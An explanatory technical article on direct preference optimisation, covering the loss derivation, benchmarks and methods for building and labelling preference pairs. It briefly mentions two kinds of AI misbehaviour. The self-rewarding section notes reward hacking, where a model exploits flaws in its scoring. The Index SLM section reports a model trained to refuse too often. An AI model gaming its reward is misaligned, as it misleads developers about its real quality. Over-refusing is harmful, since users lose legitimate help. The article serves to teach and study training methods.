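# How preference pairs are formed and weighted in direct preference optimisation

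## What does direct preference optimisation do with a preference pair?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses, normally to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. Training raises the probability of the better response, called the chosen response, relative to the other, called the rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. Many variants followed, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups under the name direct alignment algorithms. DPO remains in use, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) lists it among the components of alignment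 training, alongside RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Learning from preferences with a separate reward model

RLHF has three stages. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate good responses. They then sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, ask people which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred responses. In the last stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, written π_θ, and is a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*.

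The last stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

Here *r* is the reward and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β controls how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into text unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

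Classic RLHF works but is awkward to run. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it keeps four models in memory at once, whereas DPO needs two, the policy and the reference model. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't need to generate new text during training.

### From rewards to a loss on the policy

Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If two responses have rewards *r*(*x*, *y*₁) and *r*(*x*, *y*₂), the probability that a person prefers the first is

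$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

In RLHF a developer fits *r* to the labels and then searches for the policy that maximises it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the search has a known answer. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

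$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy π_r is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor Z(*x*) is the sum of π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) over all possible responses to the prompt. Rearranging the objective gives minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π_r, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π_r.

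In this formula, β controls how far the rewards move the best policy from the reference model. A smaller β allows a larger change. Suppose one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another's. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first response over the second by about 2.7. With β = 1, it multiplies them by only about 1.1.

Nobody can compute Z(*x*), because nobody can enumerate every possible response. The way round it is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

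$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of its own best policy, as the sum of two terms. The first is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The second, β log Z(*x*), depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the two responses' rewards, so this term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. The remaining difference requires only the responses' probabilities under the policy and the reference model, which can be computed for any language model.

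Putting the policy in training in place of the ideal one, and asking for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\right)\right],\qquad h_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here *y*_w is the chosen response (the winner) and *y*_l is the rejected one (the loser). Their log-ratios, *h*_w and *h*_l, are each the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of the response to the reference model's. The quantity inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. This is the loss a developer would use to train a reward model, except that the language model supplies the rewards.

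### What one update does

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows what happens to each pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\text{margin})\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Each gradient descent step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The same factor, β × σ(−margin), scales both pushes. It is largest when the policy's implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

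At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both of a pair's log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. After some training, the log-ratio might be +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. A log-ratio of +2 means the policy gives the response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. With β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, the implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.1, and the margin is 0.3. The loss falls to about 0.554, and the multiplier falls from β × 0.5 to β × 0.426. The table compares this state with others the same pair could be in.

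| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.1 × 0.500 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.1 × 0.426 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.1 × 0.426 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.1 × 0.574 |
| +20 | −10 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.1 × 0.047 |

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, so it does not prevent both probabilities from falling together. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one produce the same loss as +2 and −1, although in the first case the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training. Researchers call a fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO *likelihood displacement*.

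A larger β makes the multiplier shrink while the policy is still near the reference model. The multiplier drops to half its starting value at a margin of about 1.1. Reaching that margin takes a gap of 11 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1, but only 2.2 when β is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation.

Rafailov and colleagues thought the multiplier was essential. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the multiplier. On summaries of Reddit posts, unlikelihood training produced long strings of the word "when". GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's. The models in these experiments had at most six billion parameters.

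Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if a response wins, say, 70% of its comparisons in the data, DPO raises its probability while the implicit rewards predict a lower win rate, and lowers it once they predict a higher one. If a dataset contains each pair only once, with a single label, the preferred response's observed win rate in that pair is 100%, so training keeps widening the margin indefinitely, though ever more slowly. They also proved that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. This is an idealisation, because a real network shares its parameters across all responses, so training on one pair also shifts the probabilities of others. But no term in the loss steers those shifts towards good responses missing from the data.

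### The datasets and tests

Research on DPO often uses two collections of preference data. For the first, *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. DPO needs two responses per prompt, so users have to reduce the four to a pair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes the usual "binarized" version, in which the response with the highest overall score is the chosen one and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one.

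*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and picked one of two replies at each turn. In the helpful part, about 118,000 comparisons, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmless part, about 44,000, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply, so the picked reply is the worse one. The researchers did not filter workers by label quality. When they later compared their own judgements with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually hard, but label noise, meaning pairs with the worse response marked as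 chosen, is clearly common in data of this kind.

Most evaluations use four benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers each answer to one GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Such judges favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-4 Turbo's own score from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be detailed instead of concise. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length difference to zero. On this length-controlled win rate, the same change of prompt raised the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to one based on human votes. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses "AlpacaEval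 2" to mean this corrected version. Another bias remains, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and the closely related GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval. A higher AlpacaEval score after training on UltraFeedback may therefore partly reflect preferences the two models share.

IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), uses short programs instead of a judge to check responses. Its 541 prompts contain 25 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum number of sentences or a ban on commas. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score ignores stray formatting and an introductory or closing line, so it can pass some responses that break the rule. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on both IFEval and IFBench, a newer and harder test with 58 kinds of constraint.

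The other two tests are mathematical. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with 1,319 held out for testing. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), has 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Its test set has 5,000 problems, though some researchers use a subset of 500, as *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) does. A program scores MATH by comparing final answers. The large models of 2021 got between 3% and 7% of MATH right, and later models have scored much higher.

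The same training can change scores on these tests by very different amounts. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), running DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval 2 score, from 8.3% to 15.5%. Its GSM8K score rose from 75.8% to 79.5%, while its IFEval score barely changed, from 71.3% to 71.2%. A claim that one way of forming pairs beats another therefore depends a good deal on which test was used.

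### What the loss leaves open

The DPO formula takes its pairs as given. How much rides on them is visible in another result of Pan and colleagues. If the chosen responses to a prompt follow one distribution, π_w, and the rejected responses independently follow another, π_l, then the policy that minimises the loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

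and this holds even where the Bradley-Terry model does not describe people's preferences. Apart from β and the reference model, everything in that expression comes from whoever built the dataset. The builder has four decisions to make, and most variants of DPO change one or more of them while leaving the loss nearly alone.

In the recipe Rafailov and colleagues set out, the reference model writes both responses in a pair. This makes the data on-policy, meaning that the text comes from the model being trained or its starting copy. They also expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, whose responses are off-policy because other models wrote them, and they used such datasets in two of their three experiments. Where they had no matching SFT model, they first fine-tuned one on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

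Another choice is which responses to pair when a prompt has several. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each opening and used all six possible pairs. The binarized UltraFeedback dataset contains only one of the six possible pairs for each prompt, with the rejected response chosen at random.

The derivation assumes that both responses answer the same prompt, since different prompts would leave different Z terms in the margin.

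Standard DPO gives all pairs equal weight when averaging the loss and uses the same β throughout, though some variants set β for each pair. The multiplier in the gradient varies between pairs, but it depends on how well the policy already separates the two responses, not on how much better the chosen one is. Slight and strong preferences therefore enter the loss in the same form, even though annotators often knew which were which. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers record how strongly they preferred a reply, but discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

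## How can models write and label the pairs?

In the method Rafailov and colleagues describe, people compare the two responses in each pair. Developers often use models instead, because human comparisons are expensive and, as Bai and colleagues found, noisy. A model can write the responses, label them, or do both. The methods differ most in how they assign the label, which can depend on the source of each response, on a score, or on one response being an improved edit of the other.

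### Labels that follow from authorship

In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) collected responses to the same prompts from models of different strength and always marked the stronger model's response as chosen, so the pairs needed no separate labelling. They estimated that having GPT-4 label a dataset of five million examples instead would have cost about $150,000.

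Their prompts were the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset that already contained answers from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They added answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and took the ranking of the three models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard. On that leaderboard, GPT-4's answers beat InstructGPT's 95.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 83.5%, while ChatGPT's beat InstructGPT's 89.4% of the time. If these rates hold for the Alpaca prompts, about one label in twenty is wrong when GPT-4 is paired with InstructGPT, and about one in six when it is paired with ChatGPT.

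Xu and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, a small open model, after SFT on ChatGPT's answers. They trained it further and used GPT-4 to judge how often the new versions beat this baseline. One epoch (a single pass through the data) of DPO on the GPT-4–InstructGPT pairs gave a win rate of 70.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 65.1% for an epoch of SFT on GPT-4's answers. SFT did better on a second test, WizardLM, which has 218 prompts covering 29 skills, with a win rate of 71.3% compared with 66.2% for DPO. DPO worked best after thorough SFT. Three epochs of SFT on GPT-4's answers brought the AlpacaEval win rate to 72.8%, and one epoch of DPO after that raised it to 77.3%.

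The choice of models mattered too. When Xu and colleagues ran DPO on LLaMA without first doing SFT on ChatGPT's answers, the win rate was 59.6% with GPT-4–InstructGPT pairs, 56.0% with GPT-4–ChatGPT pairs and 48.6% with ChatGPT–InstructGPT pairs. They suggested that the GPT-4–InstructGPT pairs did best because their labels were the cleanest. Label quality can't be the whole explanation, because the ChatGPT–InstructGPT pairs did worse than the GPT-4–ChatGPT pairs even though, going by the leaderboard, their labels should be cleaner. The quality of the chosen response probably also played a part.

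Xu and colleagues also tried ordering the pairs from easy to hard, where an easy pair has a wide gap in strength between the two models that wrote the answers. Training began with GPT-4–InstructGPT pairs, and ChatGPT–InstructGPT pairs gradually replaced them over the epoch. This schedule beat training only on GPT-4–InstructGPT pairs on both AlpacaEval (72.5% against 70.4%) and WizardLM (71.3% against 66.2%). Another easy-to-hard schedule kept GPT-4's answers as chosen and moved the rejected ones from InstructGPT to ChatGPT. It scored higher than the GPT-4–InstructGPT pairs alone on WizardLM (75.0%) but lower on AlpacaEval (67.3%). Running the original schedule backwards, from hard to easy, had much the same effect (74.1% on WizardLM and 68.8% on AlpacaEval), so the WizardLM gains may owe more to variety in the pairs than to their order. WizardLM also has only 218 prompts, which gives its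 win rates a standard error of about three percentage points.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* argues that nearly all of the apparent benefit of AI feedback comes from a mismatch between the models involved. Developers typically used a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the answers for SFT, and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, to give the feedback. Plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than these pipelines. Some of Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since three epochs of SFT on GPT-4's answers beat one epoch of DPO without that SFT. But DPO still helped after those three epochs. It also helped Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already learned from GPT-4's answers. Orca's AlpacaEval win rate against ChatGPT rose from 50.8% to 55.0% with DPO, but was 50.4% after more SFT.

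Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar rule to an ordinary SFT dataset. The current model answers the dataset's prompts, and its answers become the rejected responses, while the dataset's answers become the chosen ones. After a round of training, the updated model writes new rejected responses and the process repeats.

Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives an idea of where this process ends. In SPIN the rejected responses come from the reference model, so π_l equals π_ref, and the formula becomes

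$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, this is π_w, the distribution of the dataset's answers. A smaller β overshoots π_w, exaggerating whatever distinguishes those answers from the model's own. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, the ratio is 1 and training changes nothing further, so the dataset's answers limit how much the model can improve.

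The labels can be wrong well before that point, because some of the model's answers will be as good as the dataset's or better. *Direct Nash Optimization Beats Bigger Models with Better Data* describes a re-implementation of SPIN that used a strong teacher model's answers as the chosen responses. This training made the model worse, leaving it with a win rate of only 16.13%. The paper suggests the cause was noisy pairs in which the student's answer was better than the teacher's.

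A single round of the same pairing has given small gains. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) paired correct reference answers, as chosen, with the outputs of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 61.3% on four question-answering tests and from 47.6% to 48.3% on four mathematical ones. The fine-tuned model already solved 55.8% of GSM8K's test problems. A model this accurate writes many correct solutions, and this method labels them as rejected unless someone removes them.

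### Scoring several samples from one model

When one model writes both responses, the label has to come from comparing them, because authorship can't distinguish them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used a reward model both to choose which samples to pair and to compare the responses in each pair.

Their argument is statistical. DPO estimates the best policy from preference pairs, and they held that the pairs should ideally come from that policy. The Bradley-Terry formula holds for any two responses to a prompt, but a finite dataset gives the most information about the kinds of response it contains. Nobody can sample from the best policy before training it. However, the best policy is just the SFT model's distribution multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled, so a developer can approximate it by sampling from the SFT model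 and throwing away low-reward responses at the right rate. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a ranking model on existing human comparisons. It reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model. Score each one by comparing it with a baseline response from the same model.
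3. Accept responses at random until there are eight. A response with score *r* has acceptance probability exp((*r* − *r*_max)/β), where *r*_max is the highest score among those not yet accepted.
4. Pair the accepted responses, let the ranking model label each pair, and train on the pairs with the DPO loss.

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.5 in the third step. At that setting, the top-scoring response is always accepted, one that scores 0.5 lower has a 37% chance, and one that scores 1.5 lower has a 5% chance. As β approaches zero, the rule keeps only the highest-scoring responses, while with a very large β it accepts every response. The right value depends on how reliable the reward model is. Their reward model agreed with the human label on 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs.

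The experiment compared three sets of preference pairs, all with the DPO loss. Standard DPO trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, whose responses came from various other models. The second version used pairs of unfiltered samples from the SFT model, labelled by the ranking model. The third added rejection sampling. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In the table, the judge columns give the share of responses that PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, preferred to the dataset's own answer. The rater columns show how often people picked each version as the best of the three.

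| Training pairs | Summaries, judge | Summaries, raters | Dialogue, judge | Dialogue, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| SFT samples, unfiltered | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| SFT samples, rejection sampling | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

Rejection sampling came first in every column, but its advantage over unfiltered samples varied a lot. On dialogue, the model judge's scores suggest that most of the improvement came from using the SFT model's own responses with machine labels, and the filter added little. On summaries, human raters liked the unfiltered version least, although the judge scored it above standard DPO. Model judges and people can evidently rank datasets differently, even when the differences are large.

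A knockout tournament is a simpler alternative to rejection sampling. Liu and colleagues put all 64 unfiltered summaries through a tournament and trained a model on the resulting pairs. Its win rate, as measured by the judge, was 71.1%, close to the 71.9% from rejection sampling. A tournament also favours high-scoring responses, because the winners appear in more pairs.

### New pairs in every round

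As training changes the policy, a dataset built beforehand becomes less typical of what the policy writes. Online AI feedback avoids this by making pairs throughout training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a separate language model judges which is better, and DPO trains on the result before the next batch. In human evaluations, this did better than DPO on a fixed dataset and better than RLHF. Developers can also change which responses training favours by rewriting the judge's instructions, without collecting new comparisons.

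A choice between two responses doesn't record how much better one is. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge agreed with people more often when it scored responses than when it picked between them. The paper's method drops the pairs and uses the scores as weights in SFT on the model's responses, and it outperformed online AI feedback in evaluations with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The performance result concerns a different training method, but the finding about scores also applies to labelling pairs.

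A model can also judge its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of five. The researchers used human preferences only at this initial stage, to filter grades written by an SFT model. They kept only the grades that ranked responses in the same order as human annotators had.

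In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four responses to each prompt and graded every response three times. Its rubric added a point for each of several qualities, such as relevance and completeness. The researchers averaged the grades, then paired the highest-scoring response as the chosen one with the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded ties. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced a second model, which wrote and graded 6,942 pairs to train a third.

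The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 9.94% after SFT to 15.38% for the second model and 20.44% for the third. These rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the rise. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the third model beat the second on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%. The models also became better at grading, as measured against human rankings. But mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expected the gains to level off with more rounds.

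When one model both writes and labels the answers, its labelling errors can affect what it learns to write. If it overrates long or confident answers, it will label them as chosen, learn to write more of them, and grade the next batch with the same bias. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that accurate rewards are hard to ensure when one model fills both roles.

A simplified version of the loop makes the problem easy to see. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the current model, π_t, gives it, and the current model also serves as the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

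$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares the odds between any two responses. If one response starts out twice as likely as another, it becomes four times as likely after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. This helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right but the model doesn't give it reliably. If that answer is wrong, its odds grow just as fast. Real self-rewarding models grade with a written rubric, which can favour a response the model rarely gives, so their training can do more than reinforce the responses that were already most likely. Still, the simplified case is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' impression that the gains came from knowledge the model already had.

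Later methods are meant to improve the judge along with the writer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, explains that a judge that stops improving leads to stagnant feedback and to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. It describes Meta-Rewarding, a method intended to address this, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements and DPO trains it to judge as well as to write. The method includes a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Because the same model makes the judgements and evaluates them, it may miss the same errors both times.

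Other work gives the judge a narrower task or more specific instructions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution. A judging prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants. Such instructions can reduce known biases, but they can't supply knowledge the model lacks. An outside judge may have the same weaknesses, but its errors don't come from the policy's own training.

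### Editing one response into the other

Two separately written responses differ in many ways, including tone, structure, length and correctness. DPO raises the probability of everything in the chosen response relative to everything in the rejected one, whether or not it had anything to do with the label. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by making the responses more alike. Their method, BMC (for "bridging and modeling correlations"), gives a language model the prompt and both responses. The model rewrites the rejected response, changing only the undesirable parts and using the chosen response as a guide. The rewritten version replaces the original chosen response, and the unedited one remains the rejected response.

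BMC also changes the DPO loss to give extra weight to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that differ between the two responses. Jiang and colleagues tested the edited pairs with the ordinary DPO loss too, which isolates the effect of the data. They trained two models on UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 as the editor. The table gives their results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a model judges the answers.

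| Model | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 16.0% | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Edited | 20.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 15.1% | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Edited | 18.6% | 13.8% | 15.9% |

For Llama 3, the edited pairs helped only on the length-controlled measure. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 became about a quarter shorter while its raw win rate hardly changed, so its length-controlled win rate rose. Mistral improved on all three measures. On the question-answering and mathematical tests, where length matters less, editing raised DPO's average accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4% and from 48.3% to 49.1%.

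A small difference between the two responses helps only if it is the one that makes one response better, so the editor has to find that difference. Jiang and colleagues tried making the responses in each pair more alike by having the SFT model continue the opening of the chosen response and using the result as the rejected response. On Llama 3 this gave a length-controlled win rate of 15.2%, slightly below standard DPO. They also divided the original UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance, a measure of how much of the text differs, and trained a model on each group. The group with the most similar responses gave the lowest win rate, 7.7%, and a group in the middle gave the highest, 10.5%.

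The direction of the edit also mattered. With the full BMC method, improving the rejected response gave a length-controlled win rate of 22.4%, while worsening the chosen one gave 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggested that language models are poor at imitating the subtle mistakes of weaker responses because they are mostly trained to write well. When the editor improved the rejected response without seeing the original chosen one, the win rate was 19.8%.

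In contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), which D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model in training writes a response and a stronger model revises it as lightly as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. CLAIR therefore needs only a prompt and a stronger model, not an existing preference pair.

With either method, some of the benefit may come from the editor's skill rather than from the closeness of the two responses. GPT-4 wrote part of every chosen response in the main BMC experiments, so training on those responses passes on some of its abilities. The result doesn't depend on GPT-4, since using an open model, Llama 3 70B, as editor gave a length-controlled win rate of 21.8%, compared with 22.4% for GPT-4. But Llama 3 70B was also far larger than the models being trained. To separate the two effects, researchers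 would need to compare edited pairs with pairs in which the same editor wrote an answer from scratch.

### Recipes from 2026

Two technical reports from 2026 show how developers combine these ideas in complete models. The more detailed one, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), describes a family of open Japanese models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models go through SFT and then DPO as the final stage of training, with no reinforcement learning.

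Most of the prompts came from the SFT data. For each one, the SFT model wrote four responses, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b judged them, scoring helpfulness from 1 to 10 or, on safety prompts, safety from 1 to 5. The models reason before they answer, and the judge was instructed to ignore differences in the length of that reasoning and focus on the final answer. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. When several responses tied for the lowest score, the developers could use two of them, producing two pairs for that prompt.

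The developers then discarded many of the pairs. On helpfulness prompts, they required the best response to score above 6 and to lead the worst by at least two points. On safety prompts, the best had to score above 3 and lead by at least one point. They also discarded a pair if one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This cap limits how much the model can learn from length alone, though the preferred answers could still be consistently slightly longer.

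Each of the two models was trained on pairs made from its own responses, with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Training ran for two epochs with β = 0.5, five times the value Rafailov and colleagues used by default.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as the judge partly because they used only models with open-source licences to build their data, which ruled out GPT-4, Claude and Llama. The same model also wrote most of the reasoning and answers for the SFT stage. The judge was therefore no stronger than the teacher, so any gain from DPO could not have come from the mismatch between a weaker teacher and a stronger judge that *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* identifies. The evaluation covers only the finished models, so it doesn't show how much DPO added.

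*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 1.9 billion parameters, from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The models it is compared with date from 2024 or earlier, so the recipe may be older than the report. The developers built more than 100,000 pairs, with a different method for each purpose. For writing tasks, a reward model scored the model's own responses. For instructions with specific constraints, such as a length limit, people wrote and labelled the pairs.

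Safety pairs need a refusal as the chosen response. The developers first paired refusals from a human-written collection with the SFT model's ordinary responses. The SFT model assigned these refusals very low probability, and training on the pairs with DPO made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to make the SFT model write the refusals itself. Li and colleagues report that training on these refusals taught the model to turn down unsafe requests without the same side effects, though they give no figures for the comparison.

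An example from Li and colleagues suggests another possible reason. For a prompt asking how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal contains an apology, a statement that it can't answer for now and an invitation to ask another question, all of which would fit almost any prompt. The model's own refusal is specific to the request, because it states that the model cannot give instructions for creating viruses. A model trained on the generic text could more easily learn to use it everywhere. Li and colleagues, however, attribute the difference to how probable each text was under the SFT model.

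DPO raised the Index model's average score only from 2.295 to 2.318 out of three on an in-house test of more than 300 prompts. Writing improved the most, from 2.469 to 2.593, while knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123.

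## Should the responses come from the model being trained?

Building pairs from a model's own responses, as LLM-jp-4's developers did, takes more work than reusing a public dataset, because every new model needs fresh responses and labels. The usual justification is that DPO can only shift probability among responses the model might plausibly write. Experiments support this claim in some settings and contradict it in others, depending on the model, the task and which of the two responses in a pair the model writes.

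### The argument for on-policy pairs

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response is missing from the data, which implies that good responses have to appear there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, add that the model must also be able to write them. In the formula for the best policy, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

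Real language models give every response some probability, so the limit is a matter of degree. With β = 0.1, a reward one point higher multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. That is more than enough for a response to overtake the model's usual answer if it starts out a thousand times less likely, but far too little if it starts out a billion times less likely.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the gradient vanishes for responses the reference model is very unlikely to produce, because the implicit reward divides by the reference model's probability and so grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This can't be true at the start of training, when every log-ratio is 0 and the sigmoid term that scales the gradient is 1/2.

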